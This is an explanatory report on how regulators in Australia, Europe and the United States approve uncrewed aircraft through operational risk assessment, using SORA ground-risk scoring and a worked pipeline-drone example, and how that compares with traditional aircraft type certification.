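# Risk-based approval of uncrewed and autonomous aircraft, compared with traditional aircraft certification

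## How traditional aircraft are approved

A civil aircraft may fly only with a regulator's approval, and for most of aviation's history that approval has begun with the design. The manufacturer proves that the design meets a published code of safety requirements, and the regulator certifies it. Operators in many countries can then buy and fly aircraft built to that design. This process is poorly suited to uncrewed aircraft, which have no pilot on board. They range from toys to machines weighing several tonnes, and the danger they pose depends heavily on where they fly. For many of them, regulators now approve a particular operation instead. They score the operation's risk and ask the operator for evidence in proportion to that risk.

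The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) in Australia, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) all use both traditional certification and risk-based approval. Suppose an operator wants to inspect a pipeline with a fixed-wing drone that weighs 60 kg, has a wingspan of 6 m and reaches 30 m/s. The drone will fly over small farms, beyond the remote pilot's sight. Following an ordinary aeroplane through traditional certification helps show what risk-based approval would spare this operator and what it might leave out.

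### Agreeing the requirements and proving the design

An aeroplane's first approval is its type certificate, the regulator's finding that the design meets the airworthiness requirements set for it. The list of those requirements is called the certification basis, and Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) settles it at the start of the project. The applicant sends CASA a three-view drawing with the expected weight, speeds, engine, structure and seating, and points out anything unconventional. A Type Certification Board of CASA specialists and the applicant's engineers then meets to discuss which rules apply.

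Most of an aircraft's certification basis comes from existing airworthiness codes. According to CASA's *Type Certification Procedures Manual* (2022), Part 23 of the Australian regulations covers small aeroplanes, generally up to 5,700 kg, Part 25 covers transport aeroplanes, and Parts 27 and 29 cover helicopters. Each adopts the matching American and European codes. The manual's fictional example, the "Acme Fastcommuter Mark 1", must meet the American Part 23 as it stood on 14 September 1987, plus twelve special conditions. The basis specifies a date because codes change while engineers are still designing. According to CASA's *Australian designed aircraft* (2022), an application stays valid for five years for a transport aircraft and three for other types. CASA can extend the period, but if the application lapses, the applicant may have to meet newer rules.

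A special condition is an extra requirement for a feature that the writers of the code did not foresee. CASA may impose one only where a novel or unusual feature makes the code inadequate or inappropriate, and the condition must neither raise nor lower the level of safety that the code sets. If CASA thinks the code is too lax, it has to change it through public rulemaking. If the code does address a feature but the design cannot meet the wording, CASA can accept a different solution, provided that compensating factors make it equally safe.

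Some aircraft fit no existing code. CASA gives airships and tiltrotors as examples, and the regulations put them in a "special class". The applicant proposes the whole certification basis and negotiates it with CASA, often borrowing from foreign criteria such as the FAA's for airships. This class matters for drones because it offers a way to certify a design with no cockpit or cabin. It also adds work for the applicant, who must agree on the criteria with CASA before the design can be assessed against them.

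Once the certification basis is set, the applicant must show that the design complies with it, and the regulator must find that it does. The applicant drafts a certification plan and keeps a checklist with an entry for every paragraph of the basis, recording whether the design complies and how the applicant showed this, such as by calculation, ground test, flight test or inspection. Even a requirement that seems irrelevant needs an entry with a reason, because CASA is concerned that an applicant who omits one without explanation may overlook a safety problem. Some of the evidence concerns how often dangerous failures may occur and how rigorously engineers developed the software.

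To check this work, CASA inspectors compare each test article with the drawings, because a load test on a wing proves little if the factory will build a different one. CASA engineers separately check installations against the airworthiness rules. CASA approves the schedule for each compliance test in advance, and its staff or delegates witness the test. It does not repeat all of the work, and may do no more than spot-check data approved by people it knows and trusts. Some findings, such as those on stalling behaviour, require a CASA pilot in the aircraft.

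The American process is similar. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides it into seven phases, from administrative groundwork to production approval, and describes testing as the most rigorous phase. In both countries, a board holds a final meeting to review any unresolved issues before the regulator issues the type certificate. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications, the operating limitations and a data sheet, and it records the standards the design meets.

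### From the design to an aircraft in service

The textbook *Airworthiness* notes that a type certificate does not authorise anyone to fly. The manufacturer next needs a production certificate to build copies of the aircraft. The regulator audits the factory's quality system to see whether it can consistently build aircraft that match the approved design. Under the FAA's *Production Certificates* guidance, the certificate holder may obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing".

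The second document, the certificate of airworthiness, covers a single aircraft. CASA's *Aircraft airworthiness certification categories and designations explained* (2000) treats it as the end point of the process, which assesses both the type design and whether that aircraft is in a condition for safe operation.

Once the aircraft is approved as fit to fly, its operator and pilots need separate approvals. An airline needs an air operator certificate, which the regulator grants after examining the company's manuals, training and maintenance arrangements, and the people in charge. Each pilot needs a licence, which the regulator grants on evidence of knowledge, skill and medical fitness. The regulator does not reassess the aircraft's design for either approval.

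An aircraft can also lose its airworthiness through wear, damage or careless modification. CASA's *UAS airworthiness framework* (2016), a discussion paper on drones, describes an aircraft as airworthy when it matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Continuing airworthiness is the work of keeping it in that state. The operator replaces parts that have reached their life limit, obtains approval for repairs and modifications, reports defects, keeps records and submits the aircraft to periodic review. It also carries out airworthiness directives, which are a regulator's orders to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type. The manufacturer has duties as well, because CASA will not certify a type without arrangements for collecting defect reports and sending out service documents. A crack found in one aeroplane can therefore lead to an inspection of every aeroplane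 of that type.

### Recognition abroad

Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty underlying international civil aviation, each member state must accept the certificates of airworthiness and pilot licences issued by the member state where an aircraft is registered. An airliner therefore does not need a new certificate for each member state it enters, provided the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum international standards. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* gives the text.

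The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, maintains those minimum standards for airworthiness in Annex 8 to the Convention. The current edition, ICAO's *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022), sets out procedures for type certification, production, certificates of airworthiness and continuing airworthiness, as well as design standards for different kinds of aircraft. The standards are deliberately broad, and national codes such as Part 23 supply the detail. ICAO once tried to define an international category of certified aircraft, but it abandoned the idea in a policy that its Council approved in 1956, according to the Annex's foreword, which GlobalSpec reproduces.

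Accepting a foreign design for use at home differs somewhat from recognising a foreign aircraft's flight. When someone imports a new type into Australia, CASA issues its own type acceptance certificate if the type comes from one of seven recognised countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. A type from any other country needs an Australian type certificate.

Drones face a further obstacle because Article 8 of the Convention forbids an aircraft without a pilot to fly over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. ICAO has been developing a parallel set of approvals for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft. The set includes a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate, and ICAO announced the last of the three in April 2024. The operator standards became effective in July 2024 and apply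 from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"* (2026) reported that ICAO was still finalising its provisions for detecting and avoiding other aircraft in March 2026.

### What changes when nobody is on board

The traditional system assumes that there are people inside the aircraft. For large aeroplanes, Annex 8 has chapters on crashworthiness, cabin fire protection, evacuation and emergency landing loads. According to ICAO's *Annex 8* catalogue entry, the standards also protect other aircraft, third parties and property. People on the ground get much of their protection indirectly, because an aeroplane reliable enough to keep its passengers safe seldom falls on anyone else.

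Traditional certification also relies on a pilot on board. The Annex has provisions on flight crew and ergonomics, and CASA's test pilots judge how an aeroplane handles and whether its cockpit works. If a light aeroplane's engine stops, the aeroplane should glide predictably and its instruments should show the pilot what has happened. The pilot is responsible for choosing a field to land in and avoiding houses. A drone's remote pilot may have only a radio link and a camera to do this with, and a failure can disable both.

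The third assumption is that many operators will use the design in many places. Part 23 sorts aeroplanes mainly by weight and use, regardless of whether they will fly over farmland or suburbs. The design must therefore be safe enough to fly anywhere its operating limitations allow. Operators can then rely on the same proof of airworthiness for different operations. CASA noted in its 2016 paper that an operator could add a type-certified drone to its approval, for any operation the certificate covers, without a further airworthiness assessment.

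When an aircraft carries no people, the risk is to people on the ground and in other aircraft. The pipeline drone at top speed has 27,000 joules of kinetic energy (half of 60 kg times the square of 30 m/s) and would probably kill anyone it struck. An FAA task force that CASA cited in the same paper associated 80 joules with a 250 g drone falling from 400 feet, and used that weight as the threshold for registration. Over empty desert there is almost nobody to strike, and the loss of the aircraft mainly affects its owner. Over a city, the same failure in the same aircraft could kill several people. An approval based only on the design would not account for this difference.

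Losing a drone can be the safe choice. A designer can fit a flight termination system, which deliberately ends a failing drone's flight before it reaches a town. This would not be acceptable protection on an airliner because there are people on board.

### Remotely piloted, automated and autonomous flight

Uniting Aviation's *Developing a global framework for unmanned aviation* applies the term "uncrewed" to aircraft ranging from free-drifting weather balloons to complex aircraft that licensed professionals fly from a distance. The latter are called remotely piloted aircraft. In the ICAO usage that AviationHunt's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* follows, an aircraft is autonomous if it does not permit a human pilot to intervene in the flight. The EU's 2019 regulation on drone operations similarly defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene.

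Automated flight counts as piloted under that distinction. EASA's guidance describes an automatic drone as one that follows a route set before take-off while a remote pilot stands ready to take over. The pipeline drone would normally fly this way, holding its course and height by itself while the pilot watches a screen. In 2016 CASA proposed accepting automatic manoeuvres in its lowest-risk category but prohibiting fully autonomous operations.

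These definitions depend on whether a person can intervene, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A crude aircraft that flies a fixed course with no radio link is autonomous, while one with advanced software and an attentive pilot is not. This causes confusion because "autonomous" in everyday speech usually means something closer to "clever". The legal sense is the useful one for safety because it identifies flights on which no human can compensate for a design fault. ICAO's new framework, which includes a remote pilot licence, is for aircraft that have a remote pilot.

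### The case for proportionate approval

CASA explained its reasoning most fully in *Part 101 amendments to provide more flexibility for airworthiness certification* (2025), a proposal about large drones (for aeroplanes, those above 150 kg). It called type certification technically and administratively intensive, disproportionate for many drone operations, and impractical for many drones that could otherwise fly safely. CASA argued that a drone operation comparable to a conventional flight should be comparably safe, but that where the risk is lower, an operator should be able to fly without a certificate of airworthiness if a sound risk assessment shows that the aircraft suits the job and endangers nobody. Its example is a large agricultural drone working in a remote area. *Aircraft and aircraft systems* (2025), part of CASA's long-term plan for the sector, also separates higher-risk drones,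 which CASA will certify by type, from lower-risk ones, which it will approve operationally.

CASA explicitly accepts that weaker assurance about the aircraft has to be offset by tighter controls or limits on the operation. It expects no loss of safety because every such flight would still need a risk assessment and CASA's approval. This argument depends on the quality of the assessments, and CASA does not support it with accident rates. It is persuasive for flights over desert, where it is easy to verify that no one is present, but becomes harder to rely on as flights move towards places where safety depends on the aircraft behaving as its maker promised.

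CASA's own guidance complicates the cost argument for waiving certification. In its 2022 advice to aircraft designers, CASA argued that most of the expense of certification would arise even without a regulator, because a competent manufacturer has to make drawings, build prototypes, run tests and write up the analysis. If so, most of the savings from waiving the certificate come from requiring less proof rather than less paperwork. Less proof may be reasonable for the pipeline operator, with one drone and one rural corridor. A manufacturer that hopes to sell thousands of drones for use over cities might do better to prove the design once, since CASA already found in 2016 that case-by-case approval was too slow and too expensive for the growth it expected.

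## Finding the approval tier for an uncrewed flight

Before gathering evidence, an operator has to find out what level of approval the flight needs. Regulators in Australia, Europe and the United States allow the least dangerous flights under general rules and assess others individually. Their thresholds differ, so the pipeline drone's operator would follow a different procedure in each place.

### Australia's weight classes and excluded flights

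Part 101 of Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Regulations sorts drones first by weight. Micro drones weigh up to 250 g, very small ones up to 2 kg, small ones up to 25 kg and medium ones up to 150 kg. Anything heavier is large. The pipeline drone weighs 60 kg, so it is medium.

The approval tier also depends on the purpose of the flight and who owns the land, as CASA's *Drone weight categories and requirements* explains. A business may fly a drone of up to 2 kg for paid work without a remote pilot licence or a remotely piloted aircraft operator's certificate (ReOC), which is CASA's approval of an organisation to run drone operations. A landholder may fly a drone of up to 25 kg over their own land without either, provided nobody pays for the service. For a drone between 25 and 150 kg, the landholder still needs no ReOC but must hold a pilot licence for that type and model.

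The regulations call these flights "excluded". The operator must still follow standard operating conditions, which include flying by day, within sight, no higher than 400 feet (120 m) and at least 30 m from people not involved in the operation. A 2016 amendment added paid work with very small drones to the excluded group. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2016), CASA expected the change to reduce the regulatory burden on those businesses, and the government's regulation reviewers thought the effects too minor to need a full impact statement.

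The payment test is only loosely related to physical danger. A contractor needs a ReOC to spray a farmer's field with a 100 kg drone, but the farmer could do the same job with the same drone without one. The rule is easier to defend as a proxy for exposure, since a contractor will probably fly more often and over more people's land.

The pipeline operator cannot use the exclusion because the farms belong to other people and the flight goes out of the pilot's sight. Flying out of sight would disqualify the operator even if it owned the whole corridor.

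### The operator's certificate and complex flights

To grant a ReOC, CASA examines the organisation's procedures and the people in its key posts, much as it does for an airline's operator certificate. A ReOC holder needs further approval for complex operations, such as flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) or close to uninvolved people. CASA reported in a speech to the industry, *RPAS In Australian Skies 2026* (2026), that approvals for flights over and near people had increased greatly since it issued simpler guidance in 2024.

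A standard BVLOS approval covers a specific area that CASA has assessed. Since 11 May 2026, CASA has required applicants for BVLOS and other complex flights to use AusSORA, its adaptation of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes SORA, a method for scoring the danger of an uncrewed operation. The score leads to a SAIL, a level from I to VI that determines how much safety evidence the operator must supply.

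CASA's *Beyond visual line-of-sight operations* describes the application process. The operator submits a form, the risk assessment and supporting documents, pays a fee, and waits several months. CASA will probably visit a first-time applicant, who has to offer a low-risk training area for the visit, for example one where flights stay below 400 feet and score no higher than SAIL II before any mitigation. If the training area differs from the intended operating area, it needs its own risk assessment. CASA can then issue a temporary approval for practice flights so the operator can refine its procedures before the inspectors arrive.

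A successful applicant receives an instrument, a legal document that lists the conditions of the approval. Operations at SAIL III or above go through a separate CASA channel for advanced operations.

Carbonix, a Sydney manufacturer, has gone through this process for an operation much like the pipeline example. Australian Flying's *Sydney drone company achieves Australian-first certification milestone* reported in July 2026 that the company had gained SAIL III approval for a long-range fixed-wing drone. It then received permission to inspect gas pipelines across the Surat Basin in Queensland, an area about the size of Belgium. According to Tarre (2026), in *Carbonix wins drone certification for Surat Basin ops*, CASA assessed the software, avionics, communications, manufacturing and maintenance as well as the aircraft. CASA based its approval on the risk assessment of an operation, which can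 include a detailed examination of the design. The approval is not a type certificate, although both articles call it a "certification".

Large drones have a tier of their own, the one that CASA's 2025 proposal on certificates of airworthiness would change.

### Operators that authorise their own flights

Assessing each area separately is slow. Senate questions published by the Parliament of Australia cited operators who said waiting times were "crippling" the industry. On 15 October 2025 CASA began a 12-month trial in which some ReOC holders could approve their own BVLOS areas. CASA's *Broad Area BVLOS Operations* (2025), the instruction that governs the trial, offers four pathways derived from SORA.

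| Pathway | Wingspan or equivalent | Maximum airspeed | People per km² | Protection for people below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Under 1 m | Under 25 m/s | Under 500 | Shelter or parachute |
| A2 | Under 1 m | Under 25 m/s | Under 2,500 | Shelter and parachute |
| B1 | 1 to 3 m | Under 35 m/s | Under 50 | Shelter or parachute |
| B2 | 1 to 3 m | Under 35 m/s | Under 250 | Shelter and parachute |

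"Shelter" means the operator can reasonably presume that more than 90% of uninvolved people will be inside structures the drone could not penetrate. The parachute must slow the drone enough that it would transfer less than 80 joules to anyone it hit. CASA's *Broad area beyond visual line-of-sight*, a plain-language summary, lists shelter and a parachute as alternatives for A2 and B2, but the instruction requires both.

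Every drone in the trial must weigh less than 25 kg and normally stay below 400 feet. It also needs a geofence, which is software that keeps it inside a set boundary, and a technical means of ending the flight if it strays.

The operator nominates one employee as the "responsible person", who assesses each new area using CASA's procedure. This person starts with the planned flight area and adds a margin equal to the distance the drone covers in 15 seconds at top speed, or 525 m for the faster drones. They then add a buffer outside the margin, at least as wide as the drone's maximum flying height. Finally, they find the most populated square kilometre in the whole area and check that its population is under the pathway's limit.

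Census figures will miss some crowds, so the procedure also requires a search for schools, sports grounds, markets and mine sites at shift change. The responsible person redraws the area to avoid them or bans flying at busy times. A similar search covers low-flying aircraft such as crop sprayers, hang-gliders and helicopters inspecting power lines. If the area passes, the responsible person signs a form and flights can begin without CASA looking at the site.

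CASA decides who may do this and within what limits. It reviews the operator's procedures, emergency plan and compliance with SORA's safety objectives. It also interviews the responsible person, who must work through two scenarios, one set by CASA and one of their own. If that person leaves, the operator can keep using areas already approved but cannot add any until CASA accepts a replacement. CASA separately assesses remote operations centres and pilots who control several drones at once. An operator has seven days to report any flight that leaves its planned area, and it must keep its data for seven years.

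RocketDNA (2025), a drone company that works mainly for mines, announced in November 2025 that it was the first to receive such an approval, and said that deployment would take days instead of months. Sphere Drones also had an approval that month (DroneDJ, *Australia’s Sphere Drones approved to self-assess BVLOS flights*, 2025). The manufacturer SYPAQ followed in September 2026 and said it could now "independently authorise BVLOS activities across Australia" (Australian Aviation, *CASA approves Sypaq for beyond visual line of sight*, 2026). SYPAQ's drones include a flat-pack cardboard model with a range of more than 100 km (Unmanned Airspace, *CASA approves SYPAQ Systems under BA-BVLOS programme*).

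The company's phrase is accurate in that SYPAQ can choose where it flies, but it could mislead about the extent of the delegation. The approval does not cover a heavier drone, a denser suburb or a greater height than the pathway allows. Approvals last up to 12 months, so one issued in September 2026 can outlast the trial, which was due to end on 15 October. CASA planned to use operators' flight reports to judge whether the pathways were safe and efficient enough to shape its later policy.

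The pipeline drone nearly qualifies under B1. CASA's description of a lightly populated environment includes "areas of small farms", and 30 m/s is within the speed limit. But with a 6 m wingspan and a weight of 60 kg, the aircraft is too large and too heavy. At that weight, it would have to come down at about 1.6 m/s, a little over walking pace, for its total kinetic energy to be below the 80-joule limit. The operator therefore needs a ReOC and a standard BVLOS approval.

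### Europe's three categories

European law starts from the operation. Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into "open", "specific" and "certified" categories, and the first of these requires no prior authorisation. A flight belongs in the open category only if it meets every condition in Article 4:

- the drone weighs less than 25 kg and carries a recognised class label, or qualifies as privately built or as an older model
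- the pilot keeps it in sight, apart from limited exceptions for an observer or a "follow me" mode
- it stays within 120 m of the ground, with an exception for flying over obstacles
- it keeps a safe distance from people and never flies over an assembly of people
- it carries no dangerous goods and drops nothing

The law defines an assembly as a gathering so dense that the people in it cannot move out of the way. A concert crowd therefore counts, though a busy street may not. Within the open category, the lightest drones may fly over individual bystanders, but those approaching 25 kg must stay at least 150 m from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. EASA's guidance also rules out autonomous flight in this category.

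A flight that breaks any Article 4 condition moves to the specific category. The operator normally submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority where it is registered, which grants an operational authorisation. EASA publishes SORA as an accepted way to do the assessment, but it does not issue these authorisations. An operator that wants to work in a second member state asks that state's authority to confirm that its safety measures suit the new location. Recognition of these authorisations is more limited than the mutual recognition of airworthiness certificates under the Chicago Convention, because the second state checks the safety measures against local conditions.

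For two standard scenarios in the specific category, the EU has already done the risk assessment, so the operator only declares that it will follow the conditions. One of these scenarios covers flights beyond the pilot's sight, but the drone must be under 25 kg and 3 m, and the operator must control the ground area. Europe also has an established form of self-authorisation, the light UAS operator certificate. The national authority can allow an organisation that holds one to approve its own operations within stated limits. Unlike the Australian trial, the EU regulation sets no weight limit for this privilege and lets the authority decide how far it extends.

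The certified category is the European tier closest to traditional aircraft certification. Article 6, together with Article 40 of the companion Regulation 2019/945, places three kinds of flight in it: those carrying passengers, those carrying dangerous goods that could put third parties at high risk in an accident, and those over an assembly of people by a drone that is at least 3 m across and designed for that use. The authority can also require certification for other flights if the risk assessment shows that nothing less would control the danger. The design and the operator then each need a certificate, and the remote pilot may need a licence.

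The pipeline drone falls into the specific category because it is too heavy for the open category and flies out of sight. It is also too large for the standard scenario, but the operator can apply to fly over farms using a full SORA assessment, unless the authority finds that the risk calls for a certified aircraft. With its 6 m span, the drone would need certification if it were designed to fly over crowds, for example to film a festival.

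The United Kingdom kept the same three categories after leaving the EU. In April 2025 its Civil Aviation Authority adopted a national version of SORA 2.5 as the standard method for applications in the specific category.

### The United States before Part 108

Part 107 of the American aviation regulations covers commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). The pilot must hold a remote pilot certificate, keep the drone in sight, and fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground or a nearby structure and no faster than 100 mph. The FAA does not require an airworthiness certificate or an operator's certificate.

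An operator can apply for a waiver of one of these limits, which the FAA grants if the applicant shows that the operation would still be safe. The FAA can waive the limits on speed and height, and the rules against flying beyond line of sight and flying several drones at once. It cannot waive the weight limit, or the line-of-sight rule for an operator that carries other people's property for payment. American delivery companies have therefore had to obtain air carrier certificates under Part 135, the rules for small charter and cargo airlines.

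Since 2021, flights over people have had their own four categories. The first covers drones that weigh up to 0.55 pounds and have no exposed blades that could cut skin. For heavier drones, the manufacturer must show that an impact would injure someone no more than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) would. The third category raises that limit to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) but restricts where the drone may fly. The fourth covers drones that hold an airworthiness certificate, so flying over people can require traditional certification even for a drone that weighs less than 25 kg.

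A drone of 55 pounds or more needs either traditional certification or an exemption under section 44807 of the US transportation code. This section lets the FAA decide, case by case, that a drone can fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, based on factors such as its size, weight, speed and how close it flies to populated areas. The operator usually also needs relief from general flight rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board. The pipeline drone weighs 132 pounds, so its operator would have to take this route.

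Such approvals tend to be specific. *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA authorised Skyways to fly its V2 drone beyond visual line of sight between a Shell facility in Louisiana and a Shell platform in the Gulf. Another company with a similar drone and platform would have to apply separately.

### The proposed Part 108

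The FAA wants to replace much of this casework with a standing rule, Part 108, which it proposed on 7 August 2025. The rule would cover BVLOS flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg), including their load. The FAA would accept a design based on the manufacturer's declaration that it meets agreed standards, and the drone would not need an airworthiness certificate.

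The operator would need either a permit or a certificate, depending on what it does, how heavy its drones are and how many it has in the air. The permits have different limits for different kinds of work:

| Work | Heaviest drone under a permit | Most drones active under a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 |
| Civic interest, such as firefighting | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 |
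| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (599 kg) | 25 |

An operator that outgrows its permit would apply for an operating certificate. The FAA would examine the organisation more closely and require it to run a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Both kinds of operator would also need the FAA's approval for the area where they plan to fly. Each would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and flight coordinators to watch over the drones, and none of these people would need a pilot certificate.

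The FAA would classify flight areas into five categories by population density, from Category 1 for the emptiest to Category 5 for the most crowded, and would attach stricter conditions as density rises. Drones could generally fly over people, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and sports events.

Under this proposal, the pipeline drone would count as an aerial surveying aircraft. It is 22 pounds too heavy for a permit, so its operator would need an operating certificate even to fly a single drone over sparsely populated farmland. An agricultural operator could fly a drone ten times as heavy over the same fields with only a permit. The difference makes some sense if crop sprayers stay over the farmer's own land while surveyors cross roads and boundaries, but the proposal uses a flight's purpose as a proxy for its danger, which a SORA assessment would not do.

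The weight limits, permits and categories could still change, because the White House had not cleared the final rule by 3 December 2026. Its regulatory review office had held the text since 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to finish the rule, so it is due by 7 December. The agency had already missed the September 2024 deadline for the proposal by almost eleven months. In January 2026 it reopened public comments on two contested subjects, the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible and right of way.

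Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, argued that the proposed rule could make BVLOS flight routine for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, but that much depends on whether its safety architecture is sound. Until a final rule takes effect, American operators must keep using waivers and exemptions.

### What moves a flight into a higher tier

In all three systems, a flight beyond the pilot's sight cannot stay in the lowest tier, with minor exceptions. The other triggers differ more between systems. European law sets no upper weight limit for the specific category, so a heavy drone flying over empty land can stay in it if the risk assessment supports that. Australia and the United States both change the rules at particular weights. Operators can check these thresholds easily, but two equally dangerous flights can end up under different rules.

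| Trigger | Australia | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Paid work above 2 kg needs a ReOC; 25 kg or more rules out self-authorised BVLOS; above 150 kg is the large class | 25 kg or more leaves the open category | 55 lb (25 kg) or more leaves Part 107; under the proposed Part 108, surveying above 110 lb (50 kg) needs a certificate |
| Place | Leaving one's own land ends the landholder exclusion; population density limits self-authorisation | Heavier open-category drones must stay 150 m from built-up areas; flight above 120 m is in the specific category | Part 107 requires authorisation in controlled airspace; the proposed Part 108 adds five density categories |
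| People underneath | Flying within 30 m of uninvolved people generally needs approval | Flying over an assembly leaves the open category, and with a drone of 3 m or more designed for it requires certification | Part 107 sets injury limits, with an airworthiness certificate as one alternative; the proposed Part 108 bans flights over large open-air gatherings |
| Function | Payment ends the landholder exclusion | Dropping material leaves the open category; carrying passengers or high-risk dangerous goods requires certification | Delivery for payment cannot get a line-of-sight waiver; the proposed Part 108 sets permit limits by type of work |

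## Scoring the risk to people on the ground

The pipeline operator's application to CASA starts with a description of the flight and a score for the danger to people below, known in SORA as the ground risk class. The ground risk class and a score for the danger to other aircraft together determine the SAIL.

### SORA's origin and its safety target

According to ICAO, JARUS created SORA because conventional approval processes were too burdensome for drones, the technology was outpacing regulation, and existing rules differed from country to country. JARUS circulated a first draft among its members in April 2016 and published version 1.0 in 2017, version 2.0 in 2019 and version 2.5 in May 2024. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) lists contributors from regulators, including CASA, EASA and the FAA, and from companies that need this kind of approval, such as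 Wing, Zipline and DJI. The EU adopted version 2.5 through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. JARUS chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does, reasoning that society already accepts that risk. The target is the same for every flight, whether over desert or city. Because it is a rate per hour, expected deaths still rise as a fleet flies more.

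The target excludes crew members and anyone else who has knowingly accepted the risk. It also excludes damage to critical infrastructure, because countries differ in how they weigh it. JARUS recommends a separate assessment with the infrastructure's owner, so the pipeline operator would have to consider the damage a 60 kg aircraft could do to the pipeline.

### How a death rate becomes a class

A drone kills someone on the ground only if the operator loses control of it and somebody is in its path when it comes down. SORA multiplies the two:

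deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × deaths expected per loss

"Loss of control" covers crashes, unplanned flight terminations and any departure from the volume where the operator intended to fly. The left side of the equation is fixed at one in a million. If each loss would kill 0.01 people on average, the operator can lose control once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. Over an area with ten times as many people, the limit is once in 100,000 hours.

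Expected deaths per loss depend on how many people are exposed and how much ground the falling aircraft sweeps. JARUS calls this ground the critical area and gives the formula for it in Annex F of SORA. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reproduce the formula, which describes an aeroplane gliding into the ground at 35 degrees and then sliding.

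For the pipeline drone, the calculation goes like this:

- The aircraft sweeps a strip 6.6 m wide, which is its wingspan plus 0.3 m on each side for the width of a person.
- It is below head height (1.8 m) for the last 2.6 m of its glide.
- It keeps 65% of its horizontal speed on impact and slides about 17 m before its energy drops below 290 joules, which the model treats as non-lethal.
- A circle as wide as the strip is added for the ends, and the total is cut by 40% because obstacles will stop some aircraft early.

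The result is about 97 m². Multiplying this area by the number of people per square metre gives the number of people expected in the aircraft's path, and the model counts all of them as deaths. Sheltered people are not exposed, so if 90% of the population is sheltered, expected deaths fall to a tenth.

SORA turns the product into a class with a logarithm:

ground risk class = 7 + log₁₀ (people per m² × critical area in m²)

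At class 7, each loss of control is expected to kill one person, so the operator may lose control only once in a million flight hours. Each step down in class cuts the expected deaths per loss to a tenth and allows ten times as many losses. Operators can calculate the class for their own aircraft with CasEx, a software package that implements the mathematics of Annex F. In its *Example 1*, a 5 kg aircraft with a critical area of 84 m² flies over 3,000 people per square kilometre. The raw score is 6.4, which the operator rounds up to 7.

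### The Australian table

Most applicants can skip the formula and look up their class. The table in CASA's *AusSORA* (2026) has a column for each range of aircraft size and speed, and a row for each population band.

| Area | People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground (participants only) | n/a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
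| Isolated (mountains, remote desert, large bodies of water) | Under 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Scarcely populated (forest, large farms) | Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Lightly populated (small farms, lots of 4 acres or more) | Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Sparsely populated (homes or businesses on lots of 1 acre or more) | Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Suburban (houses on small lots, low-rise flats) | Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
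| High-density metropolitan | Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Assemblies of people | Over 50,000 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

The upper limit of each population band is ten times that of the band below. The critical area also rises tenfold from one aircraft size column to the next, from 6.5 m² for the smallest aircraft to 65,000 m² for the largest, according to EASA. Moving up one population band or one size column therefore usually adds one to the ground risk class. If the class is still above 7 after any reductions, the operation is outside SORA's scope, and JARUS suggests the certified category.

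The printed classes are a little more lenient than the formula. An aircraft with a critical area of 650 m², the maximum for the 8 m column, flying over 50 people per square kilometre, the top of that density band, has a raw score of 5.5. That rounds up to class 6, but the table gives 5. The published values do not come from multiplication alone, because CasEx's code for generating the tables includes an adjustment labelled "conservative compensation". The difference matters most when both the critical area and the population density are close to the upper limits for their column and band.

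Shelley objects in *Ground Risk Model for UAVs* that SORA's ground risk keeps rising with drone size even where the probability of a fatality does not. The objection seems weaker against columns based on critical area, because a 600 kg drone can strike more people than a 60 kg drone, even though either would kill a person it struck.

### What CASA changed

Much of Australia has almost nobody on it, but SORA 2.0 had only three population bands and did not define them numerically. CASA's *SORA 2.0 ground risk assessment* (2024), an interim instruction that AusSORA replaced, explained that people commonly took the lowest band, "sparsely populated", to mean about 250 to 300 people. A flight over ten people therefore received a score meant for many more. SORA 2.5 added bands down to five people per square kilometre, and CASA added the "isolated" band below that.

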